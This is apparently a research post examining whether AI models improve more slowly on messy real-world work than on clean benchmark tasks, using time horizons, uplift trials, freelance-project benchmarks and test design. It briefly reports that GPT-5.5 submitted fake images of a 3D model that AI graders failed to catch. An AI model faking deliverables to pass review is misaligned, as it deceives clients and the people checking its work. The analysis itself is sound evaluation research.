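The gap between METR's and OpenAI's results also depends on the choice of 80% success as the threshold. If OpenAI's agents succeed on 80% of 12-minute tasks and 46% of 2.8-hour tasks (the middle of the two-to-four-hour range on a logarithmic scale), a logistic curve through these two points gives a 50% horizon of about 2.1 hours. METR's 50% horizon of 27 hours is 13 times as long. At 80%, METR's horizon of 4.5 to 7 hours is 22 to 34 times as long as OpenAI's 12 minutes. The gap roughly doubles because success falls more gradually with task length in OpenAI's work than on METR's tasks, so OpenAI's agents do better on long tasks than the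 80% figure suggests and fail surprisingly often on short ones.

Impossible tasks would produce this pattern, an objection Naam also addresses. Staff sometimes ask for things that can't be done, or that nobody could do from the instructions given, while benchmark designers try to remove such tasks. If 10% of requests are impossible, an agent has to succeed on 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. The next table shows how much this shortens the measured horizon if the log-odds of success on the possible tasks fall by 0.6 with each doubling of length.

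| Share of impossible tasks | 80% horizon shortened by | 50% horizon shortened by |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | a factor of 2.2 | a factor of 1.3 |
| 15% | a factor of 5.0 | a factor of 1.5 |
| 17.5% | a factor of 11 | a factor of 1.6 |
| 20% | no 80% horizon exists | a factor of 1.8 |

At high success rates, a horizon calculated from work records therefore depends heavily on the share of impossible tasks, which has little to do with task length. That share barely affects the 50% horizon. As far as the debate over Naam's figures shows, nobody has published the share for either company, and a share near 15% would account for a good part of his ratios.

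The exact ratios also call for caution because a small difference in ability could change them a lot. The company horizons of 9 and 12 minutes lie in the 2-to-30-minute range where Nguyen and Fithian found METR's tasks about equally hard for models. If the companies' tasks behave similarly, a slightly better model could have a horizon of 30 minutes, which would lower Naam's ratio for OpenAI from 33 to 13.

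### Is the gap growing?

Naam argues that the gap is growing because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose more slowly from June to October than forecasts predicted. But a forecast that overestimates the rate of progress will increasingly diverge from any set of records, whether the tasks are clean or messy.

The comparison also depends on detecting small changes in success rates. At 3.6 months per doubling, four months of progress should lengthen a horizon 2.2-fold. But on the gently sloping curve that OpenAI's figures imply, that gain would raise success on 12-minute tasks only from 80% to 86%. A slight change in how the company estimates success, or in what staff ask for, could hide that six-point increase. By the calculation behind the table, a rise in the share of impossible tasks from 10% to 15% would cancel slightly more than four months of progress.

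OpenAI's figures for two-to-four-hour tasks cover a longer period and are less sensitive to such things because they are nearer the middle of the scale. They rose from 23% to 46% between March and October, an increase of 1.05 in log-odds. The number of horizon doublings this represents depends on how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons measures this steepness.

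| If the 80% horizon is shorter than the 50% one by | Doublings, March to October | Doubling time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| a factor of 4 (METR's tasks, low end) | 1.5 | 4.6 months |
| a factor of 6 (METR's tasks, high end) | 2.0 | 3.6 months |
| a factor of 11 (OpenAI's work, from Naam's estimate) | 2.6 | 2.7 months |

METR's figure of 3.6 months lies inside this range. On the most direct reading, OpenAI's agents improved at real research tasks about as fast as models improved at METR's cleaner ones, which is some evidence against a large gap between the two rates. If the horizon in OpenAI's work had doubled every 7.2 months, success on these tasks would have risen from 23% to between 33% and 37% with METR's slopes, well short of 46%.

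Both readings use one company's records, and both could be true. Most of the gain on longer tasks may have come before June. Or agents may have become able to do longer tasks while still failing a persistent share of short ones, in which case the 50% horizon would grow quickly and the 80% horizon would hardly move. The 80% horizon matters more for deciding whether to leave an agent unsupervised, while the 50% horizon is probably more useful for judging whether capability on messy work is growing at all.

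### Which tasks do staff hand over?

The tasks probably changed, though all of this assumes they stayed roughly the same. OpenAI's September report found that agents were handling increasingly complex tasks as well as succeeding more often. Grouping tasks by length only partly solves this, because a three-hour task can be routine or very tricky.

Two made-up histories show how much a change in the mix of routine and difficult tasks could matter. Both use tasks of the same length and reproduce OpenAI's 23% and 46%.

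| | Harder tasks over time: March | October | Easier tasks over time: March | October |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Success on routine tasks | 30% | 70% | 60% | 60% |
| Success on difficult tasks | 10% | 30% | 10% | 10% |
| Share of tasks that are routine | 65% | 40% | 26% | 72% |
| Overall success | 23% | 46% | 23% | 46% |

In the first history, staff give the agents harder work as the agents improve. If the mix of tasks had stayed as it was in March, October's success rate would have been 56%, so ten points of progress don't appear in the record. In the second history, staff learn what the agents are good at and stop giving them other work, but the agents don't improve.

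The second history is hard to believe in full, because models improved so much on every fixed set of tasks during those months and OpenAI describes the work as getting more complex. But people surely learn what to delegate, and that probably explains some of the record. The record more likely understates progress than overstates it, though nobody can tell by how much from the totals.

The same applies to the mix of departments. With success rates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for inference code, shifting ten in every hundred tasks from monitoring to inference lowers the overall rate by more than five points, even if the agents haven't changed. A company that starts using agents for inference work would therefore seem to progress more slowly than one that keeps them on monitoring.

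The messiest work may not appear in the records. OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. As long as nobody asks agents to choose the next project, their average success rate won't reflect how poorly they might do it. If staff later begin to delegate those decisions, the average could fall in the same year that models first become useful for making them.

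Records from more companies would help to separate these effects, but Anthropic, whose records might matter most, has published the least. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on internal evidence from Anthropic, but the company redacted most of what METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. Naam, who uses little or no Anthropic data for this reason, calls the redactions irresponsible. Publishing the redacted evidence might not have ended the argument, because, according to METR, much of it had several plausible interpretations and Anthropic's own researchers were very unsure how to put it together.

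## Can time saved or money serve as the common unit?

Hours saved and money paid apply to every kind of work, and people care about both directly. If a new model saves a programmer ten hours on clean tasks and a manager ten hours on messy ones, the savings look equal, and comparing them requires no theory of ability or difficulty. But the size of a saving depends on which tasks we count, and prices depend on the market as well as on what AI can do. So far, neither measure shows whether models improve more slowly on messy tasks, though trials that give everyone the same task may be a way to find out.

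### METR's trials with software developers

Uplift is how much faster or better people work with an AI system than without it, or than with an older one. To measure it, METR asked experienced open-source developers to list issues they planned to work on in their own projects, then randomly chose the issues on which they could use AI. These issues are messier than most benchmark tasks because the work requires knowing the project and has to satisfy the people who run it.

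The table gives the results of METR's first trial and of the follow-up that METR (2026) reported in February.

| Trial | Change in working time with AI | Confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| From August 2025, 10 returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| From August 2025, 47 new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

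The slowdown has since ended, but at the time it suggested a large gap between AI's level of performance on clean tasks and on messy ones. AI was slowing developers down in their real work while the best models had 50% time horizons of about an hour on METR's own tasks.

The follow-up covered more than 800 tasks, and both of its confidence intervals include no change. METR thinks the true speed-up was larger than the trial measured. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting issues that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Other developers declined to take part, partly because METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Some participants ran several agents at once and worked on something else while they waited, so they struggled to say how long each task had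 taken. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) still concludes that newer models speed developers up materially, but it calls this kind of trial unreliable now.

Withholding tasks from a trial could also distort the measured rate of progress. Suppose AI halves the time for four of ten equally long tasks and doesn't help with the rest. The true saving is 20%, but if developers withhold two of those four tasks, the measured saving will be 12.5%. A year later, AI cuts the time for the same four tasks by 80%. The true saving is now 32%, but if developers withhold all four, the measured saving will be zero. If AI helps most with clean tasks, developers will mostly withhold clean tasks, and the trial will understate progress more on clean work than on messy work.

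Surveys avoid this problem because they can ask about all of a person's work. METR (2026) asked technical workers separately about speed and about value, meaning what they, their team or their leadership would find valuable. The median self-reported gain in value among 349 respondents was 1.4 to 2 times. METR gives reasons to doubt that the gain was this large, and its first trial had already shown that developers' estimates of their own speed-up can be quite unreliable.

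### One fixed task for everyone

METR has since tried a simpler design in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot from November. Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud randomly assigned participants to work with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to make the same fine-tuning script (a program that trains an existing model further) run faster. People using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what people using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

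With a fixed task, participants can't withhold the work that AI would speed up most, or switch to work that suits their model. Nobody has to work without AI, which should make it easier to recruit people who now depend on it. Counting only active time leaves out the hours an agent spends running by itself. The 1.8 compares the times taken to reach the same result, so it doesn't depend on how one scores the script's speed.

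However, the trial used only one task, and it was a clean one because a computer can time a script. METR could repeat the trial with a messy task, such as writing a research plan, and have experts grade the plans without knowing which model helped.

The two speed-ups might still not be comparable. Suppose the newer model adds five points to the score people reach in any given time, on both tasks. If doubling the working time adds five points on the clean task, people with the newer model reach the same score twice as fast as people with the older one. If the messy task is writing a research plan, and doubling the time adds only two points because quality depends mostly on having a good idea, they reach it 5.7 times as fast. The same improvement in quality then looks almost three times as large on the messy task. Researchers could check for this by recording how scores rise with working time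 on each task.

A company's whole research effort raises a similar problem, because one has to decide what counts as the same result. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises METR's 11-week assessment of Anthropic, which estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. METR tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. The speed-up estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when the data include other companies' models. Lorica considers it unclear how far the finding applies to more complex work, since much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers.

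### Old tasks, new tasks and value

Outside a fixed-task trial, people change which tasks they do in response to AI. In May, METR (2026) distinguished three kinds of uplift to account for this.

- Uplift on old tasks is the time that people's pre-AI tasks take without AI, divided by the time those tasks take with it.
- Uplift on new tasks is the same ratio for the tasks people choose once they have AI.
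- Uplift in value is how many times more valuable their output becomes for the same working time.

In one of METR's examples, an engineer spends an eight-hour day writing documents and code changes. A document takes an hour with or without AI, but AI cuts the time for a code change from five hours to one. METR assumes that the value of the day's work is the square root of the product of the number of documents and the number of code changes. Under that assumption, the engineer gets the most value by spending half the day on each, with or without AI.

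| | Without AI | With AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Documents written in a day | 4 | 4 |
| Code changes written in a day | 0.8 | 4 |
| Time for the old tasks (4 documents, 0.8 changes) | 8 hours | 4.8 hours |
| Time for the new tasks (4 documents, 4 changes) | 24 hours | 8 hours |
| Value of the day's work | 1.79 | 4 |

Uplift is 1.67 on the old tasks, 3 on the new tasks and 2.24 in value. The old-task figure leaves out the benefit of writing more code now that coding takes less time. The new-task figure is too high as a measure of value because, without AI, the engineer would never have spent 20 hours writing those four code changes.

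Economists call this the index-number problem. When phones get cheaper and people buy more of them, the measured fall in the cost of living depends on whether the index uses the old shopping basket (a Laspeyres index) or the new one (a Paasche index). *Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) applies a classical theorem about price indices to show that uplift in value lies between the other two. The theorem assumes that people choose the tasks that give them the most value, and that doubling everything they produce doubles its value. METR notes that the order could reverse in practice, for example if people misjudge how much AI helps them.

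The choice of basket can even decide whether clean or messy work gained more. Suppose AI makes every step of clean work twice as fast, while messy work resembles the engineer's day, with half the time going to steps that AI makes five times faster and half to steps it doesn't speed up. Uplift on clean work is then 2 on either basket, while uplift on messy work is 1.67 on the old basket and 3 on the new one. Messy work probably is uneven in this way, since even choosing a team's next project includes some fairly clean steps, such as collecting the results of earlier projects.

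Measuring uplift in value instead requires knowing how well more of one output makes up for less of another. In a July note, METR (2026) used a formula that makes this explicit:

*U* = [β*g*^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1))

*U* is the uplift in value, β is the share of time that went to coding before AI, and *g* is how many times faster coding has become. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), is higher when extra code can more easily replace other work. If coding took half the time and is now five times faster, *U* is 1.67 when code and other work are useful only in fixed proportions (σ = 0), 2.24 as σ approaches 1, as in the engineer's example, and 3 when σ is 2. METR doesn't know which value of σ fits AI research, so it tests a range.

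If each batch of code requires as many hours of human judgment as it now takes to write, even instant coding would only double a researcher's output. Slow gains in output could therefore mean that messy work is the bottleneck, but they wouldn't show how fast models are improving at that work.

New-task uplift is most misleading when AI leads people to do tasks they would never have done by hand. Cunningham and Whitfill call these "Cadillac tasks". One of the two researchers began building personal apps with Claude Code once Claude Opus 4.5 could produce a working app from a single request. Suppose an app would have taken 40 hours by hand and now takes one. New-task uplift is 40, but the app was worth less than 40 hours of work to its owner, who would otherwise have built it already. Cunningham and Whitfill suggest that such tasks partly explain why workers report feeling two to ten times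 as productive while national productivity grows only modestly.

Records of AI use can also overstate how much time AI saves. In 2025, Tamkin and McCrory estimated that the Claude chatbot raises productivity by about 17%. They found that people regularly use Claude for around 11% of tasks, weighted by wages, and estimated that it cuts the time for those tasks by 80%. METR thinks the result is probably too high, because people tend to bring Claude the requests it handles best. A fivefold speed-up in translating one paragraph needn't apply to all of a translator's work. Similarly, if managers give AI only the clean parts of a messy project, a record that assigns the time saved to the whole project will overstate progress on messy work.

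### Which freelance projects could AI complete?

Money is another way to compare different kinds of work, because clients already pay for both spreadsheets and animations. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, a benchmark built with the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, tests AI agents on freelance projects. The Decoder reports that it has 240 projects from 358 verified freelancers, worth about $144,000 in total, or $600 each on average.

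新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the method. The projects come from the freelance platform Upwork and cover 23 fields, including architecture, audio production and data analysis. Half took a professional more than 11.5 hours. An agent receives the client's brief and files and must deliver finished work. Human evaluators then compare its work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

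The index is messier than most benchmarks because its projects are real commissions and only people can judge the results. But a project with a written brief and the necessary files is still much cleaner than deciding what a team should do next.

| Results published | Best system | Automation rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| Before July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 with Claude Cowork | 4.2% |
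| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The first three scores appear in the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) attributes the last to Anthropic's published comparisons, and also gives about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

This is very fast progress on fairly messy work, and it counts against any claim that models have stalled there. Hinchcliffe notes that the leading score has doubled roughly every three months, which looks slightly faster than the 3.6 months for METR's time horizons. But the score measures the share of projects completed, while time horizons measure the length of task a model can do. The share also can't keep doubling, since at this pace it would pass 100% in about four months.

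Better models are only part of the reason for the rise. For the July tests, the Center for AI Safety added a second agent that checked the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for corrections. Fable 5 also had a budget of up to $150 per project, compared with $50 for the other models. To measure how quickly the models themselves are improving, researchers would have to retest older models with the same setup and budget.

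They would also need human graders. 新智元 reports that the Center for AI Safety tried AI graders, which ranked the models roughly correctly but overstated GPT-5.5's score nearly threefold and Opus 4.8's about 2.5-fold. In one case GPT-5.5 submitted fake images of a 3D model, which a grader could detect only by opening the 3D model and inspecting its shape. The time people needed for a project also didn't predict how hard it was for AI, so time horizons wouldn't work well for these projects.

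The automation rate counts every project equally, whatever its price. A score of 15.8% is 38 projects out of 240. If those 38 were worth the average $600 each, they would make up 15.8% of the total value, but if they were small jobs worth $100 each, they would make up less than 3%. Progress could therefore look fast by project count and slow by dollar value, or the reverse.

The value to a client also depends on what failures cost. If each of Fable 5's attempts had used its full $150 budget, an accepted project would have cost about $950, more than the average price. With the same budget and a 41.3% success rate, it would cost about $360. Clients would have little reason to pay $950, but some might pay $360 if they could check the work cheaply. Revenue might therefore stay near zero through years of steady improvement and then rise suddenly.

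GDPval-AA, another test of professional work, ranks two of the same models in the opposite order. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, calls the gain on the Remote Labor Index large and important but notes that Opus 5.5 still beats Fable 5.2 on GDPval-AA. This suggests that even a purely economic measure of progress on messy work would depend on which jobs it includes.

### Are economic measures the least bad?

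Lewis reviews benchmark scores, capability indices and time horizons, and tentatively concludes that economic measures are the least bad summary of AI progress. The amount people will pay for a better model shows how much they value the improvement, though it may not show how much more capable the model is. Almost everyone would see that a doubling of unemployment matters, but they would have to ask whether a capability index reaching 300 does. Economic measures also avoid much of the argument over what "AI capability" means.

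This is a good reason for a policymaker to follow economic data, but Lewis's own objections show that the data don't help much with comparing rates of improvement. AI companies' revenue and investment are growing roughly exponentially, while any effect on employment remains hard to detect. Some of the demand may depend on subsidies, or on AI companies and their suppliers financing one another. People also take time to adopt new tools. Lewis thinks models may have been good enough to transform programming before people had the products and habits needed to use them.

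Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, also observe that AI's economic impact seems to be growing more slowly than its benchmark scores. They attribute this gap partly to benchmarks being easy to grade and to developers sometimes training for them. That would fit with AI improving faster on clean tasks than on messy ones, but slow adoption could also produce the gap.

Competition can also turn small differences in ability into large differences in income. Lewis gives the example of the footballer Zinedine Zidane, who didn't run ten times as fast or kick ten times as hard as a typical professional. The best players still earn far more than the rest, perhaps because a slightly better team wins most of the prizes. If buyers of clean work all choose the best model while buyers of messy work can't tell which is best, a small improvement to a model could earn its developer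 a lot from clean work and very little from messy work.

Prices also change as AI improves. Suppose a clean report costs $100 today and better AI cuts the price to $10. Each extra report then adds a tenth as much to a total measured in money, so progress on clean work seems to slow down because AI has become so good at it. Meanwhile, messy work may become more expensive through what economists call the Baumol effect, in which rising productivity in some jobs also raises wages in jobs where productivity hasn't risen, because employers compete for the same workers. Using today's prices throughout would avoid the shift but give a different answer from using later prices, which is the index-number problem again.

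Much of the messiest work has no price. A client can buy an animation from a freelancer because someone can write a brief for it, but few companies buy decisions about their next research project, which salaried employees make as part of their jobs. If a team leader makes such a decision in an afternoon, it costs a few hundred dollars in wages, though it may commit a budget of millions. An AI that chose better would save little in wages, but its results might be worth a great deal. The team couldn't measure that value because it would never find out how the rejected projects would have turned out.

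## What would a decisive test require?

A decisive test would give several generations of models clean and messy versions of the same tasks and check whether the lag between the versions grows. Each requirement rules out a different explanation of the result. Existing benchmarks meet some of these requirements, and results from the closest one suggest that models have recently been catching up on tasks with incomplete instructions, which are one kind of messiness.

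### Hypotheses fixed in advance

Researchers who choose a measure of progress after seeing the scores can often find one that gives the answer they expected. To prevent this, they should publish their hypotheses before seeing the scores and state them in terms of lag, meaning how much later models reach a given score on messy tasks than on clean ones. They could predict that the lag will stay constant, grow or shrink as models improve. Changing the scale doesn't change the lag, as long as both kinds of task share the new scale and it keeps the scores in the same order.

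Researchers should also say how large a change in the lag would matter. Suppose they count the lag as constant if it changes by less than three months while success rises from 30% to 70%. To conclude that it is constant, they would need a 95% confidence interval for the change that lies entirely between −3 and +3 months. Without such a rule, a study too small to detect a rate gap could be mistaken for evidence that there isn't one.

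### Two versions of the same task

If the messy tasks are about different subjects or need different skills, those differences could explain a growing lag. Matched pairs remove this explanation. To make them from the leap-year function, for example, researchers could change one feature at a time:

- Vague goal: the request says only that customers are complaining about dates.
- Missing context: an old discussion explains which calendar rule the company uses, and the agent has to find it or ask.
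- No answer check: the agent doesn't get the file of tests.
- Irreversible mistakes: the agent can't restore an earlier version.

Changing one feature at a time matters because different gaps in the instructions have very different effects. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) has six incomplete variants of each of 48 tasks, some with a piece of information made ambiguous and others with it left out. Agents given full instructions succeeded 76.5% of the time.

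| What the instructions leave unclear | Success when ambiguous | Success when missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The goal | 25.0% | 12.5% |
| The context, such as which data to use | 27.8% | 19.4% |
| The constraints, such as which files are off limits | 33.7% | 0.0% |

Missing information did more harm than ambiguous information in all three rows, but nobody answered the agents' questions. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *LHAW* that vague wording can be particularly hard for agents because they make confident wrong assumptions, whereas an omission may prompt them to ask. Which kind of gap is worse may therefore depend on whether someone is available to answer.

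*AppWorld-UL* (2026) varies one messy feature at a time in tasks set in simulated apps. Its 516 tasks cover requests that need clarification, requests that can't be carried out and actions that need approval. A full test would also need some task pairs with several messy features at once, since real work usually has more than one.

Removing information from a task can accidentally turn it into a different clean task. For example, "find all users aged 18 to 34" without the ages becomes "find all users". An agent can do that perfectly and still fail by the original standard. Pu and colleagues ran agents on 233 shortened tasks from one benchmark and threw out 18 that had changed in this way.

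The clean versions need checking too. *TestJack* (2026) reports that 29 of the 113 tasks in DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, had underspecified instructions, even though the benchmark's developers had written and reviewed them. If the clean versions are already vague, the test will understate the difference between clean and messy work.

Finally, researchers have to say which work the pairs represent. *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows* (2026) argues that no coding benchmark is realistic for everyone, so benchmark builders should name the intended use and measure what those users do. Researchers could draw tasks at random from, say, all the software jobs that took a group of companies more than an hour last year. This would keep them from picking, even unconsciously, the jobs where messiness causes the most trouble.

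The test's designers also shouldn't choose task pairs by how current models perform on them. Some of those models' failures on the messy versions will be bad luck, so the next generation would seem to catch up even if it were no better.

### One standard of success

Stricter grading of messy work could by itself make progress on messy tasks appear to lag. The test therefore has to apply the same standard to both versions of a task, unlike double grading, which applies different standards to the same work. Experts would grade both versions, even where a program could grade the clean one. They would not know which version's instructions the work followed, or whether an old model, a new model or a person had done it.

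A fixed standard must also be achievable. In AM-Bench, agents scored 0% on tasks with missing constraints. They finished 77.5% of these tasks, slightly more than with full instructions, but every finished attempt broke a rule they hadn't been told about. Greater ability would not reliably raise that score unless agents could find out the rules or learned to ask and got answers.

Each messy task therefore needs a source for the missing information, such as old documents or a person who answers questions. If a vague request has two sensible readings and nobody can say which is right, graders should accept both.

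### Old and new models on equal terms

Engineers usually put more work into the newest model's prompts and tools, so a rise in its scores may partly reflect their effort. Giving every model the same prompt doesn't solve this. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could tell vague instructions from complete ones, using three prompts that encouraged questions to different degrees.

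| Encouragement to ask | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neutral | 60% | 74% |
| Moderate | 84% | 74% |
| Strong | 76% | 89% |

The newer model leads by 14 points with the neutral prompt and trails by 10 with the moderate one. It leads by five when each model gets its best prompt. A fair test would give engineers the same number of hours to prepare each model, using practice tasks that aren't in the test, and give every model the same budget for each attempt.

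The harness, the software that manages an agent's tools and memory, raises the same problem. In AM-Bench, switching from one harness to another raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's average success on incomplete instructions by 8.6 points and lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's by 8.1. Each change is nearly as large as the 10-point difference that the sample size calculated below is meant to detect.

Old models also have to remain available. Kwa and colleagues could no longer get the original GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 models, so they tested replacements that OpenAI described as equivalent. Researchers can avoid this problem by using open-weight models, which they can store and run themselves, though these trail the best closed models by some months.

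### People's results on both versions

The messy version of a task may be harder only because it contains more work. To find out, researchers would randomly assign skilled people to one version of each task and record how often they succeed and how long they take. If people take twice as long on the messy version, and AI time horizons double every 3.6 months, models should reach the messy version about 3.6 months after the clean one because of length alone. If the actual lag were eight months, researchers could attribute the remaining 4.4 months or so to messiness.

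Extra work can also make a lag grow. Suppose messiness doubles the time people need on easy tasks but multiplies it by eight on hard ones. The added length alone would then produce a lag of 3.6 months on the easy tasks and 10.8 months on the hard ones, even if models handled messiness as well as people do.

A decisive test would need to record people's success rates as well as their completion times. On AXRP, the host Daniel Filan pointed out that people who can solve a simple differential equation may do it about as fast as other people multiply two-digit numbers. Fewer people can solve the equation, so in that sense it is harder, but the difference doesn't show up in the times of those who succeed. Success rates would also identify broken pairs, where nobody can do the messy version.

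### Secret tasks and scores away from the limits

Kwa wrote for METR that developers can train on anything a program can grade, so anyone building a benchmark that doesn't overestimate real-world performance would essentially have to create more realistic training environments than the AI companies do. If the tasks in a test leak, a newer model may score higher because it was trained on them. Expert grading makes such training harder but doesn't prevent it, because a developer can train another model to imitate the experts' grading.

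An older comparison suggests how much familiarity can matter. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025) tested coding agents on fresh issues when leading systems had reported scores above 60% on the public SWE-bench Verified. The best combination of agent and model solved 23% of fresh issues from the projects that SWE-bench had used and 19% from other projects, even though those were generally simpler.

Running a closed model usually means sending the tasks to its developer, so keeping the answers private isn't enough. Scale Labs, which runs many public rankings, lists a model only if its developer has not seen the prompts before. A simpler approach is to test every generation of models at once, after the newest has finished training. None of the models could then have learned from the test, though researchers would need new tasks to repeat it.

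Success rates should also not be close to 0% or 100%, where real progress may not change the score. The best models already get over 99% on SWE-Bench Pro V2, according to Scale Labs, so it has almost no room left to show progress on clean coding tasks. Very high success rates are hard to measure, too. Kwa estimated that measuring a time horizon at 99% success would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of task lengths, with well under 1% of them mislabelled.

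### How many tasks?

Suppose an old and a new model each attempt *N* clean and *N* messy tasks once, and all the attempts are independent. Each of the four success rates, if near 50%, has a variance of 0.5 × 0.5/*N*, or 0.25/*N*. The difference between the gain on clean tasks and the gain on messy tasks involves all four rates, so its variance is 1/*N* and its standard error is 1/√*N*.

For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference at the usual 5% significance level, that difference must be about 2.8 standard errors. To detect a 10-point difference, such as a gain of 20 points on clean tasks and 10 on messy ones, researchers need

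*N* = (2.8/0.10)² = 784 tasks of each type.

A test needs fewer tasks if both models attempt the same ones, because differences in task difficulty then largely cancel out. A correlation of *r* between the two models' results multiplies the required number of tasks by 1 − *r*. Kwa and colleagues found an average correlation of about 0.73 between models. But their tasks ranged from seconds to many hours, and models tend to agree on very easy and very hard tasks, so 0.5 is a safer guess for tasks of medium difficulty.

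Matching clean and messy versions further reduces the number of pairs required if models tend to improve on both versions of the same tasks. If the correlation between the two gains is *c*, the required number is also multiplied by 1 − *c*. With *c* at 0.3, it falls to 784 × 0.5 × 0.7, or about 274 pairs. But *c* could be close to zero, so the main reason for matching is to make the comparison fair.

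The next table adds the effect of repeated attempts. It assumes a correlation of 0.8 between one model's attempts at the same task, because in METR's data such attempts usually all succeed or all fail.

| Design | One attempt per task | Eight attempts per task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Different tasks for each model and version | 784 | 647 |
| Both models attempt the same tasks | 392 | 255 |
| Clean and messy versions are also matched | 274 | 137 |

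Without matching, attempting each task eight times instead of once reduces the number of tasks needed by less than a fifth, because most of the uncertainty comes from which tasks are in the set. Matching cancels much of that uncertainty, so luck in single attempts makes up more of what remains, and eight attempts halve the number needed. But graders then have four times as much work to grade. With four generations of models, 137 pairs attempted eight times produce 8,768 pieces of work, compared with 2,192 for 274 pairs attempted once.

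METR's suite has 228 tasks. If METR split it into a cleaner and a messier half of 114 tasks each, the smallest difference it could detect would be about 26 points by the simplest calculation. If both models attempted the same tasks eight times each, the number of attempts Kwa and colleagues used, it could detect a difference of about 15 points.

A messy version of every METR task would give 228 pairs, more than the 137 required. However, Nguyen and Fithian count only 79 families of related tasks in the suite. If results within a family have a correlation of 0.3, the 228 pairs provide only as much information as about 145 unrelated ones. Many of the tasks are also too easy for current models, including the 66 that take people a few seconds, so METR would probably still need to write new ones.

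### Which benchmarks come close?

Ambig-SWE is one of the few benchmarks with matched clean and messy versions of each task and results for two generations of one model family. Vijayvargiya and colleagues took 500 issues from SWE-bench Verified and had GPT-4o write a vague summary of each. Agents received the full issue, the summary alone, or the summary and access to a simulated user who knew the details. When required to ask this user questions, Claude Sonnet 3.5 reached about 80% of its success rate on the full issues, and its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, reached 89%.

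On this measure, the newer model gained proportionally more on the vague versions than on the full issues. The gap in percentage points also shrank, unless success on the full issues rose by a factor of more than 1.8. But Sonnet 4 had up to 100 turns per task, while Sonnet 3.5 had 30. The issues were also public, so their solutions may have been in the training data. This could help most on the vague versions, because a model that has memorized a solution hardly needs the details.

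*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) covers more generations. It changes 300 coding and database tasks so that each has three to five "blockers", which are missing, ambiguous or contradictory details. Agents discover many of the blockers only after starting work, and they can ask a simulated colleague about them. A task counts as solved if any of three attempts succeeds.

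| Model in April 2026 | Coding, full information | Coding, with blockers | Database, full information | Database, with blockers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 86.0% | 17.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 90.7% | 39.3% |

Newer models do far better with blockers. In Scale Labs' current *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* ranking, which combines both kinds of task, GPT-5.4 scores 10%, GPT-5.5 40% and GPT-6 Astra 65%. Claude Opus 4.6 scores 38%, Opus 5.5 59% and Fable 5.2 77%.

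The ranking has no scores with full information, but GPT-5.4 had earlier averaged about 77% in that condition. The GPT models could therefore gain at most about 23 more points with full information, while they gained 56 points with blockers. This means the gap between the two conditions, in percentage points, has shrunk by at least nearly half.

The answer is less certain in log-odds. The gain with blockers is 2.87, and success with full information would match it by rising from 77% to 98%. Such a rise is plausible because the coding tasks come from SWE-Bench Pro, and the best models now score over 99% on version 2 of that benchmark.

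The lag for Claude models can also be estimated, at roughly nine months. Opus 4.6 averaged 80% with full information in early 2026, and Fable 5.2 came close to that with blockers in November. The true lag could be longer, because earlier models may have already reached 80% with full information. Researchers would also need to measure the lag at other success rates to see whether it is growing.

The setup may also have changed. Opus 4.6 scored 24% with blockers in the April results and 38% in the current ranking, a 14-point difference that is larger than the 10 points the sample-size calculation is meant to detect. GPT-5.4's score hardly changed, so I would put more weight on the GPT comparison. Either comparison would be much stronger if Scale Labs reran all the models on both versions.

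Other benchmarks could supply many pairs cheaply. In *Asking What Matters* (2026), GPT-5 turned 500 coding issues into 1,500 incomplete ones, and people checked 50 of them. For *Dialogue SWE-Bench* (2026), a model wrote opening requests that left out key details, and people reviewed them all and changed only 13%. Writing incomplete instructions therefore seems easy. Having experts grade the work and people attempt both versions would cost far more.

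### What each result would mean

The table gives five possible results. In each, the best models reach 30%, 50% and 70% success on clean tasks in months 0, 6 and 12.

| Messy tasks reach 30%, 50% and 70% | Lags in months | What it would support |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Months 8, 14, 20 | 8, 8, 8 | A level gap without a rate gap |
| Months 8, 18, 28 | 8, 12, 16 | Slower progress on messy tasks |
| Months 8, 11, 14 | 8, 5, 2 | Faster progress on messy tasks |
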